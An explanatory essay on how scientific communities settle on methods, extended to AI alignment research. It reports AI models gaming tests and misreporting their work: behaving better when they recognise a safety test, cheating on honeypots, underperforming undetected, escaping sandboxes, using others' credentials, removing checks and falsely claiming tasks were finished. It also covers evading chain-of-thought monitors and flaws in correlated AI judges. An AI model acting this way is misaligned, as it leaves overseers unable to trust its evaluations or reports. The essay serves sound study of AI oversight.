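The effect can occur even with a 10-point difference between methods, as in the five-team example, because those teams run only ten trials at a time. The better method's expected lead is one success, while random variation in the count is typically about 1.5. If the better method succeeds 51% of the time and each batch has 1,000 trials, the expected lead is ten successes and the typical variation is about 16, so the two problems are about equally hard per batch. A problem can therefore be hard because the methods are nearly equal or because the experiments are small.

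Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that researchers have better options than hiding results from one another. Evidence keeps accumulating if some researchers are stubborn or sometimes test a method they think is worse. A field can also require a minimum amount of data before anyone drops a method. In the five-team example, even a single team that ran 100 trials before deciding would abandon the better method less than 2% of the time. But Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the mechanisms that produce diversity can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

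### The missing historical example

For years, philosophers' standard example of researchers settling on a wrong answer together was the study of peptic ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his method was unsuitable for detecting the spiral bacteria that turned out to be the main cause of ulcers. On the usual account, his study led researchers to abandon the bacterial theory until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s.

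*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) checked this account against English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only 4 of the 162 papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained words related to acid. Researchers had apparently lost interest in the bacterial theory before Palmer published. The search covered one database and one language, so it could have missed active work elsewhere, but it leaves little reason to blame Palmer's study.

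A replacement example is hard to find. Radomski and colleagues argue that when a good theory faces problems, scientists usually split into rival camps instead of all abandoning it. More people might also notice a mistake if it is widely read. The best evidence for the effect in people comes from laboratory experiments in which groups sometimes did better on difficult search problems when members had less information about one another's attempts. In a 2025 review, Zollman counts these experiments as support for the models but acknowledges that many of the models' large-scale predictions remain untested.

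### How funders can bias a field without corrupting anyone

The researchers in Zollman's model all measure success the same way. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) drops that assumption and adds a funder with an interest in the answer. It starts from the history of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, many cardiologists believed that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard judged drugs by whether patients survived, which took years to establish. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

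Drug companies mostly funded research that used the quick measure. After Winkle identified potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, companies cancelled their contracts with him. Morganroth kept his funding and became influential, but he had held his views about method before he worked with industry. The quick measure became the default even among researchers without company money. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. Estimates of the number of people they killed range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

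Conflicts of interest existed, but Holman and Bruner argue that they were not the main cause of the disaster. To show that a funder can mislead a field without conflicts of interest, they simulated 20 researchers comparing no treatment, which works 50% of the time, with a drug that works 45% of the time. Each researcher measures success slightly differently, so the drug looks better by some measures than by others. The company funds anyone whose method makes the drug appear to work more than 48% of the time. The money pays for extra trials but cannot itself change what a researcher believes, since everyone follows Bayes's rule.

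Researchers occasionally leave, and each newcomer copies the measuring method of someone already in the field. The chance of copying researcher *k* is proportional to *E*ₖ, the number of trials that *k* runs per round:

P(copy *k*) = *E*ₖ / (sum of *E* over all remaining researchers)

Unfunded researchers run 50 to 100 trials per round, and in one version of the model funding adds another 100. If everyone else runs 75, funding one researcher who would also have run 75 raises that person's chance of training the next newcomer from about 5% to 11%. The funded researcher also produces more of the data that colleagues learn from. Over many rounds, the company's preferred way of measuring success can spread through the field even though no researcher has changed their mind for money.

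In the simulations, more industry funding made the group less likely to settle on the better option, but only when researchers measured success in different ways. Diversity therefore has opposite effects in the two models. In Zollman's model, disagreement about which method is better helps the group because someone keeps testing each one. In Holman and Bruner's, researchers disagree about what counts as success, which lets a funder choose the most convenient definition.

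Public funding isn't necessarily a remedy. If a public agency rewards the most productive researchers, it will favour people whose productivity came from company money, and Holman and Bruner found that, without further restrictions, independent funding makes the bias worse. They also consider a policy of ignoring applicants' work for industry. A company's influence need not mislead, since the same selection would have pushed the field towards the truth if the drug had been better.

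### What gatekeepers let through

Large studies of real fields suggest that established scientists and journals affect which ideas get attention. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive. After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published over 8% more on average. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

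The comparison is convincing because a premature death is unlikely to happen just when a field becomes ready for new ideas. The findings suggest that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a living leader. They don't show that the leader was wrong, because even a highly cited paper can be mistaken. The newcomers' arrival also shows that these fields could still change direction.

In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping* (2015), Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published somewhere. The three journals had rejected the 14 most cited, 12 of them without outside review. In a philosophical preprint, *The Paradox of Reform Resistance* (2026), Rolfes calls this a direct measure of the system's failure.

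But editors at leading medical journals reject about 80% of submissions without outside review, according to Rolfes, so editors choosing at random would have rejected about 11 of the 14 papers at that stage. A journal that accepted 6% of submissions at random would reject all 14 about 42% of the time. The figures therefore give no sign that the journals recognised exceptional papers, but they don't show a bias against them either.

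Siler and colleagues also found that, among the rejected papers, those that editors had turned away at once later received fewer citations than those they had sent to reviewers. Papers that reviewers scored higher also received more citations, whether or not the journal had accepted them. Editors and reviewers seem to have judged ordinary differences in quality fairly well, at least as far as citations can measure quality.

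Early success can also lead to later funding, much as in Holman and Bruner's model. Rolfes cites a study of over two billion euros of research funding, in which applicants who scored just above the cut-off for a grant received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those who scored just below it. There was no demonstrable difference in research quality between the two groups. Some of the gap arose because unsuccessful applicants applied less often afterwards.

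### Why institutions resist reform

Scientists have published much of this evidence about their own institutions, and Rolfes asks why so little changes. He proposes four mechanisms. People find familiar arrangements natural and defend them, even when those arrangements harm them. Grants and prestige bring more grants and prestige. People with power also decide what counts as a good question or good evidence. Finally, the people institutions choose to design reforms have usually succeeded under the existing rules.

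His main example is open access, the movement to make research free to read. Publishers partly absorbed it by charging authors instead of readers, which kept their position and moved the barrier from reading to publishing.

Rolfes accepts that psychology is a counter-example. After many of its findings failed to replicate in the early 2010s, researchers began to register their plans in advance and share their data. He argues that reforms of method can succeed if they fit a field's existing standards, while reforms that threaten power and revenue consistently fail. This claim is testable only if someone decides in advance which reforms are threatening. Otherwise, people can label any successful reform harmless afterwards. Rolfes also acknowledges that the evidence often fits more than one of his mechanisms.

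Rolfes describes a natural experiment at Canada's health research agency. When reviewers focused on the applicant, women received lower scores than men with equivalent records. The gap was smaller when reviewers focused on the proposed research. A field might therefore correct some of its biases by changing what reviewers assess, without replacing the people in charge.

### Do the models apply to alignment research?

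Nobody seems to have published work in 2025 or 2026 that applies these network models to AI safety research, so any application is an argument by analogy. The analogy is weakest at the models' most important assumption. Researchers in Zollman's model see whether each trial succeeded, whereas alignment researchers usually see only a proxy for alignment, which may mislead them.

Suppose that in the five-team example the new method still works 60% of the time and the old one 50%, but the available test misses some of the new method's successes and records a success rate of only 45%. The table shows the chance that researchers abandon the better method after pooling different numbers of trials.

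| Trials | Test records the true 60% | Test records 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 50% |
| 50 | 6% | 72% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 99.9% |

More data protects the field when its test is accurate, but makes the wrong choice nearly certain when the test is misleading. Separate teams that share a test produce correlated evidence, so alignment researchers would need different kinds of test as well as more data.

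Other assumptions in Zollman's model also fit alignment research poorly. The old method's success rate is known and constant in the model, but developers keep releasing new systems, and a technique that worked on one might fail on the next. Researchers can also combine several techniques instead of choosing between two. And some evidence arrives without testing, as when ordinary users exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days, though ordinary use would not expose faults that an AI system conceals.

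The models fit better where success is easy to observe. Researchers can check from records whether a coding agent opened every file it claimed to have reviewed, so those comparing two ways to prevent false claims would be in much the same position as Zollman's medical researchers. Here, a small first experiment could lead several teams to drop the better technique, and requiring more trials before anyone gives up would reduce that risk.

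Holman and Bruner's model may be more relevant to the harder questions, because it allows researchers to disagree about how to measure success. An AI developer could fund safety researchers whose tests tend to produce reassuring results, without asking anyone to change a finding. If those researchers then ran more studies and trained more newcomers, their tests could become standard. To look for this effect, someone could record which tests researchers favoured before they received company funding, then track changes in their output and in the tests their students chose. These changes could be compared with those among similar researchers who received no company funding.

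## Can tests look better while a system stays misaligned?

A test that is accurate at first can later become misleading. A model may learn to recognise the test and behave differently during it, or training may remove the sign that the test detects without fixing the fault. Either way, scores can improve while behaviour in ordinary use stays the same.

### How often models recognise tests

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming, tried to reduce scheming in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, by training them to read and reason about a set of rules against it before acting. According to OpenAI, the rate of covert actions in the tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) acknowledges that the models' growing ability to recognise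 the tests makes these results harder to interpret.

According to the researchers' summary, the share of cases in which o3 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5% after the training. For o4-mini, the share rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. In an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Models can therefore get better at recognising tests even when nobody is training them to pass a safety test.

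Written mentions of being tested are too rare to explain the whole fall in covert actions. If o3 had taken no covert actions whenever it mentioned a test, and had otherwise behaved as before, its rate would have fallen only from 13% to about 12.7%. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The researchers also inserted or removed sentences such as "This might be an alignment test" in the models' reasoning, and the rate of covert actions changed. They concluded that awareness of being tested probably caused part of the improvement.

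More recent figures are higher, though developers don't all measure the same thing. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with a system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model. The card includes results from an automated audit in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected something it did. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

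The main criticism in cheema's post is that the card says little about whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to adjust the other safety results.

Other developers' models also recognise tests. According to thezvi's system card commentary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that Neo Research found two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can tell when they are being evaluated. The trend isn't equally clear on every measure. For Claude Opus 4.8, written mentions of tests increased while another of Anthropic's measures moved in the opposite direction, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*.

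### What recognition does to a measured rate

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of cases when it doesn't recognise a test, and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, then:

measured rate = *m* × (1 − *a*)

If a model's true rate of misbehaviour is 10%, the measured rate is 8% when the model recognises a fifth of the tests and 1% when it recognises nine tenths. The table compares these two versions with a third that misbehaves half as often but never recognises a test.

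| Version | Misbehaviour in unrecognised cases | Tests recognised | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 1% |
| C | 5% | 0% | 5% |

A developer who picks the version with the lowest measured rate of misbehaviour will pick B, because B recognises tests best. In ordinary use, B would misbehave twice as often as C. B would still have a lower measured rate than C if it recognised more than half of the test cases.

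If the developer knew what share of the tests B recognised, they could divide 1% by 0.1, the share it did not recognise, to get the true rate of 10%. But when B recognises most tests, a small error in that share can change the estimate a lot. A developer who believed that B recognised 80% of the tests, instead of 90%, would estimate the true rate at 5% and see no difference between B and C.

A small independent experiment suggests Fable 5.2 behaves somewhat like version B. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) used a honeypot, a test that offers a tempting opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating rate only from 57% to 53%.

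Fable 5.2 also cheated in about 10% of attempts across a wider set of honeypots, a third of the rate of the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it seemed to lie about its work, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 did. peralice calls the findings very tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and the comparison with and without the extra line used a single environment.

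Anthropic's own tests show a larger improvement. The company placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Across more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox 39% of the time, Mythos 5.1 21% and Mythos 5.2 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This improvement is harder to interpret because Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested.

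Greater awareness probably doesn't account for all of this improvement. If the 35% and 43% from the automated audits applied to the sandbox tests, and models never escaped when they recognised a test, the escape rate would have fallen from 21% to about 18%. But most of the sandbox scenarios could only be solved by escaping, which may have made them much easier to recognise than the audits.

### When models do worse in tests

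Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reported that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

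The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, a test that would call for the opposite response. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the test cases with real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

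OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. A test can give the wrong rate of misbehaviour and still rank models correctly. Such a test would be enough to choose between two versions, but not to decide whether either is safe to release.

### How training uses up a warning sign

A warning sign can stop being informative even if a model never recognises a test. Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a model, of which 100 have a fault. A warning sign appears in 80 of the faulty versions and in none of the others. If a version shows no sign, the chance that it is faulty is 20 in 920, or about 2%.

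The developer then trains the models until the sign disappears. In 40 of the 80 versions the training repairs the fault, and in the other 40 it removes only the sign. That leaves 60 faulty versions out of 1,000, fewer than before, but the check can't find any of them because none shows the sign. A developer who still trusted the check's old record would put each version's risk of being faulty at 2%, when it is 6%.

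Tests can look better while a system stays misaligned because training that penalises a sign of misalignment rewards a model equally whether it becomes aligned or only stops showing the sign. Which happens more often depends on which is easier to learn.

The problem matters especially for written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and developers monitor these steps for signs of misbehaviour. If an automated grader penalised suspicious reasoning during training, a model could learn to leave it out without changing its actions. OpenAI says its automated graders do not see a model's written reasoning, which avoids direct pressure on it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 also mentions a practice of not training on the chain of thought. A 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors called the chain of thought a valuable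 but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't remove all selection pressure. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misalignment during training and uses the results when deciding whether to continue, change or pause a run. If staff continue the runs with few flags, they favour models that produce few flags, whatever the reason. This pressure is much weaker than the pressure from a grader that scores every attempt, and ignoring the flags would defeat the purpose of monitoring.

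### The written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that the model's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that the system card called the decrease in monitorability "substantial". *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes passages of the card that report the decrease in OpenAI's standard evaluations too, not only when testers encouraged the model to evade its monitors.

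When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade detection, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes went undetected in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. These tests measured what Astra could do when instructed. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

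One of those other results is harder to interpret if monitoring has become less effective. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how much of that misbehaviour monitors catch. If monitors caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 60% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean that misbehaviour had fallen by a third. If they caught only 40% of Astra's, it would not have fallen at all. OpenAI's internal monitoring covers actions as well as reasoning, so detection may have declined much less than the reasoning results alone suggest.

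In November OpenAI reported that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Thezvi thinks monitoring written reasoning will soon have little value where it matters most. OpenAI had already drawn a milder conclusion from the September results, that developers need auditing methods that don't rely on the chain of thought.

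### Recovering the lost information

Interpretability could provide some of this information. Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated its tests. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, which quotes the system card, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but other results changed little. The original tests may therefore have understated some kinds of misbehaviour.

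Another explanation Anthropic offered is that the model may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case the same suspicion would protect real users. The intervention reduced written mentions of tests but had less effect on unspoken awareness of them, so it doesn't show how the model would behave with no such awareness.

Internal readings can show that a model recognizes a test even when it doesn't say so, but they also miss cases. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports clear internal signs of awareness with no written mention in 6.5% of the model's turns, written mentions without a clear internal sign in 0.8%, and both together in 0.3%. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. Someone who read only the text would have missed more than 95% of the turns with clear internal signs, while the internal readings alone would have missed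 nearly three quarters of the turns in which the model mentioned a test.

Developers can also make tests more realistic. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue from the same point. For coding tasks, a second language model imitates the responses of the software tools, using a snapshot of the original files and a record of earlier responses. This removes many of the artificial cues found in tests that researchers write from scratch, but inconsistencies in the imitated responses can still reveal that the model is being tested. Newer models may also detect simulations that earlier models did not.

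Observing real use avoids this problem but takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than one session in 10,000, a developer would need to observe about 30,000 sessions without a failure, using a monitor that would have caught one. Safeguards that block dangerous actions also prevent developers from seeing what a model would have done next.

To find rare failures, OpenAI uses auditor agents, AI systems that repeatedly change a task in search of misbehaviour. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

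These methods make the problem more manageable, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use several of them together. Combining them gives less protection if the methods' errors are correlated. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that Anthropic's automated evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

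### Safety scores that follow capability

Some safety tests partly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and found that many of the safety scores rose as capabilities did. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

If the correlation between a safety score and capability is 0.8, differences in capability account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in the safety score. The benchmark might still measure something worthwhile, since a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But a higher score would be weak evidence that safety work had caused the improvement.

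Developers have since introduced tests of more specific behaviour. The GPT-6.2 system cards cover whether agents get around restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, exceed their permissions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Results on such tests don't always improve with capability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. But Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was less well aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models. Researchers would need to repeat the 2024 analysis on the newer tests to find out how strong the correlation is now. They would also need to account for evaluation awareness, since a more capable model might score better because it recognises more tests.

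A model can also pass a consistency test while being consistently wrong. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes a gradual form of this, called "epistemic drift", in which a model's answers keep agreeing with one another but move away from the facts. The article presents no measurements of such drift in AI systems, and Kinne founded a company that offers a method for detecting it. The distinction between consistency and accuracy is still useful, because asking a model the same question many times can't reveal an error that it repeats every time.

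### Independent checks and Navaie's code

Most published figures on evaluation awareness and monitorability come from developers testing their own models. Navaie identifies the lack of independent verification as one of five gaps in research practice. The others are a focus on average rather than worst-case performance, limited release of evidence, narrow treatment of uncertainty, and weak rewards for criticism and negative results.

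Nine of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent check. One met the standard for transparency, and one met the standard for complete reporting. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and all four were about red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or robustness. The other six, on learning from human feedback or interpretability, reported no such results.

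With so few papers, these shares are very uncertain. For a practice found in none of *n* papers, the upper end of the 95% interval that Navaie uses is

1.96² / (*n* + 1.96²)

which is 27.8% when *n* is 10. Even if one alignment paper in ten cited independent verification, a random sample of ten would contain none about 35% of the time. The pilot therefore suggests that the practice is uncommon, but can't show that it is absent. Navaie, who coded these papers alone, plans a study of at least 30 with two coders.

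To close the gaps, Navaie proposes a code of eight principles. Researchers should:

- release their materials, or explain what they are withholding and why
- report failures, funding and conflicts of interest
- match their claims to the strength of the evidence
- have another team verify major safety claims
- preserve data and models in a form that others can cite and use
- subject safety claims to red-teaming
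- keep a register of what remains uncertain
- state what a result does and doesn't imply for decisions.

Exploratory work would have to meet only a few of these demands, while claims that a developer uses to justify deployment would normally have to meet all eight. The code is meant to make claims easier to check, not to certify that a system is safe.

To try the code, Navaie scored eight influential papers on each principle, giving 0 if a practice was absent, 1 if it was partial and 2 if it met the standard. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed on about 20 of the 24 scores. The weighted kappa was 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement is encouraging, but it is based on very few papers and doesn't show whether research that scores well is more reliable.

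All eight papers scored zero for uncertainty accounting. Navaie writes that independent verification was also near zero in every group of papers, but the published averages are between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four groups. The discrepancy may matter less than it seems, because a paper could earn a 1 for strong checks by its own authors. Even with these averages, it is possible that none of the eight had an outside check.

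Researchers might treat the code itself as a target and produce impressive documents that satisfy the scoring rules without doing the work behind them. Navaie proposes random inspections and a lottery to decide which major claims another team must verify. If the lottery picked one claim in ten, a laboratory with five unsupported claims would have about a 41% chance of having at least one checked. The verifying team would still need a test that the model didn't recognise, because repeating the original test on version B would give the same reassuring 1%.

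## Would automating alignment research hide its errors?

Independent checks of safety claims take skilled people a lot of time, and there may soon be far more claims to check. A leading proposal for aligning very capable AI systems is to have AI agents do a growing share of the alignment research. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that this plan could lead researchers to deploy a dangerously misaligned system while believing it was safe, even if none of the agents were scheming.

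### How each AI would help certify the next

Under the plan, developers build a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers to align Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. If this overall safety assessment is reassuring enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The hope is that if each step is small, an agent that people have good grounds to trust can help them check a slightly more capable one, and that repeating this will let them check systems far beyond human ability.

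A mistake anywhere in the chain affects everything after it. Suppose each assessment independently has a 5% chance of clearing a scheming agent. Over ten generations, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp research tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task doesn't, and competent experts may disagree about the result. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement about them is systematically flawed. They needn't be a problem otherwise, since people can tell whether a picture shows a bus without being able to define one. Two examples of the dangerous kind in alignment research are judging what results on alignment proxies imply about the real system and combining those results into one probability. Researchers who want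 a more capable model face less of this problem because they can usually measure capability directly.

Early on, people would make most of the difficult judgements while agents ran experiments and searched for bad behaviour. Even then, the agents would make many small choices about which behaviours to look for and how to present what they found. Later, agents would invent the metrics and write the assessments, and people would act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. A flaw in one of these metrics would carry over into all the research that relied on it.

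An agent that learns from flawed human judgements will tend to reproduce the flaws. Human reviewers will tend to miss these errors because they would have made the same ones.

### Why AI errors may be harder to find

People also publish research with hidden errors, so the argument depends on AI-made errors being harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect this.

Automating alignment research could hide its errors partly because developers train agents to win human approval. Suppose that of 100 research reports, 70 are sound, 20 have flaws that reviewers notice, and 10 have flaws that they miss. The reviewers reject the 20 and accept the other 80, so the only flaws left are the ones they missed. Human authors face the same selection, but an agent trained on many such verdicts can get steadily better at producing reports that pass review, whether or not they are sound.

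Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Because agents share weights and training data, they are more likely than human researchers to make the same mistakes as each other.

The volume of research also makes errors harder to find. Reviewers with more papers to read will check each one less carefully, and a larger body of evidence can contain more hidden connections. Singh (2025), in *Epistemic Destabilization*, models this as a race between the production of claims and the capacity to check them, but uses no data. If output doubled every year while checking capacity grew by 20% a year, reviewers who can check everything now could check only about a fifth of the new output after three years. A method for aligning a superhuman system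 might also depend on concepts that no human reviewer can follow.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. But people caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how many errors survive review in AI-made research compared with human research. The concern about incomprehensible arguments applies to systems that don't exist yet.

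In most fields, later work eventually exposes hidden errors. Bowkis and colleagues think this happens readily in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less so in psychology, where they are hard to verify. In alignment, people might discover that an assessment was overconfident only when the system it cleared causes a catastrophe. This argument applies best to faults that stay hidden until they do irreparable damage. Trial and error can correct many others, as when OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. But a scheming system would have reason to hide its aims for as long as people could still intervene, so success in correcting visible faults is weak evidence that developers would catch scheming.

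### What ten passed tests are worth

A calculation shows how far correlated evidence can distort an overall safety assessment. Suppose researchers initially put the chance that a model is scheming at 20%. They run ten tests, each of which catches a scheming model half the time and never accuses a sound one. The model passes all ten. If *L* is the chance that a scheming model would pass them all, Bayes's rule gives:

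P(scheming) = 0.2 × *L* / (0.2 × *L* + 0.8)

If the tests are independent, *L* is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.02%.

Now suppose that all ten tests rely on one assumption, such as that a certain framework correctly describes how agents behave, and that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model passes every test. *L* is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.101, and the chance that the model is scheming is about 2.5%. This is a hundred times higher than before, although the test results are the same.

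| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if the tests are independent | Chance of scheming with a 10% risk of a shared false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

After the first few tests, more tests of the same kind add almost no evidence, and tests of a different kind help much more. If five of the ten tests relied on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 10% chance of being false, the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.4%.

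The result also depends heavily on the 10% chance that the assumption is false, which is a fuzzy judgement. If that chance were 1%, the chance of scheming would be about 0.3%, and if it were 30%, about 7%. The tests give little warning of a false assumption, since ten passes raise its probability only from 10% to 12%.

Real evidence has more complicated connections. Bowkis and colleagues point out that studies can be dependent as a group even if every pair is independent. For example, if someone tosses two coins and places a third heads up when they match and tails up when they don't, any two of the three coins are independent, but together those two determine the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

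### How often AI judges are wrong together

Researchers already use language models to judge other models' answers, and agreement among several judges can look like strong evidence. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they instead match on 91%, that is halfway from 82% to perfect agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this basic measure to account for which wrong answers the models chose and how confident they were.

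Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike. All nine models they tested as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge put a small Qwen model's accuracy at 71% and a larger Llama model's at 67%, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

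More recent studies estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, the panel provides about as much information as this number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 (1/0.39). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

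Kohli's panel included models as old as GPT-4o. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer ones in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, using pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Using different companies' models didn't help, because errors correlated about as strongly between companies (0.42) as among three of Google's models (0.40). In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

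| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small downloadable models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 21 configurations labelling shop products | 0.36 | 2.6 |

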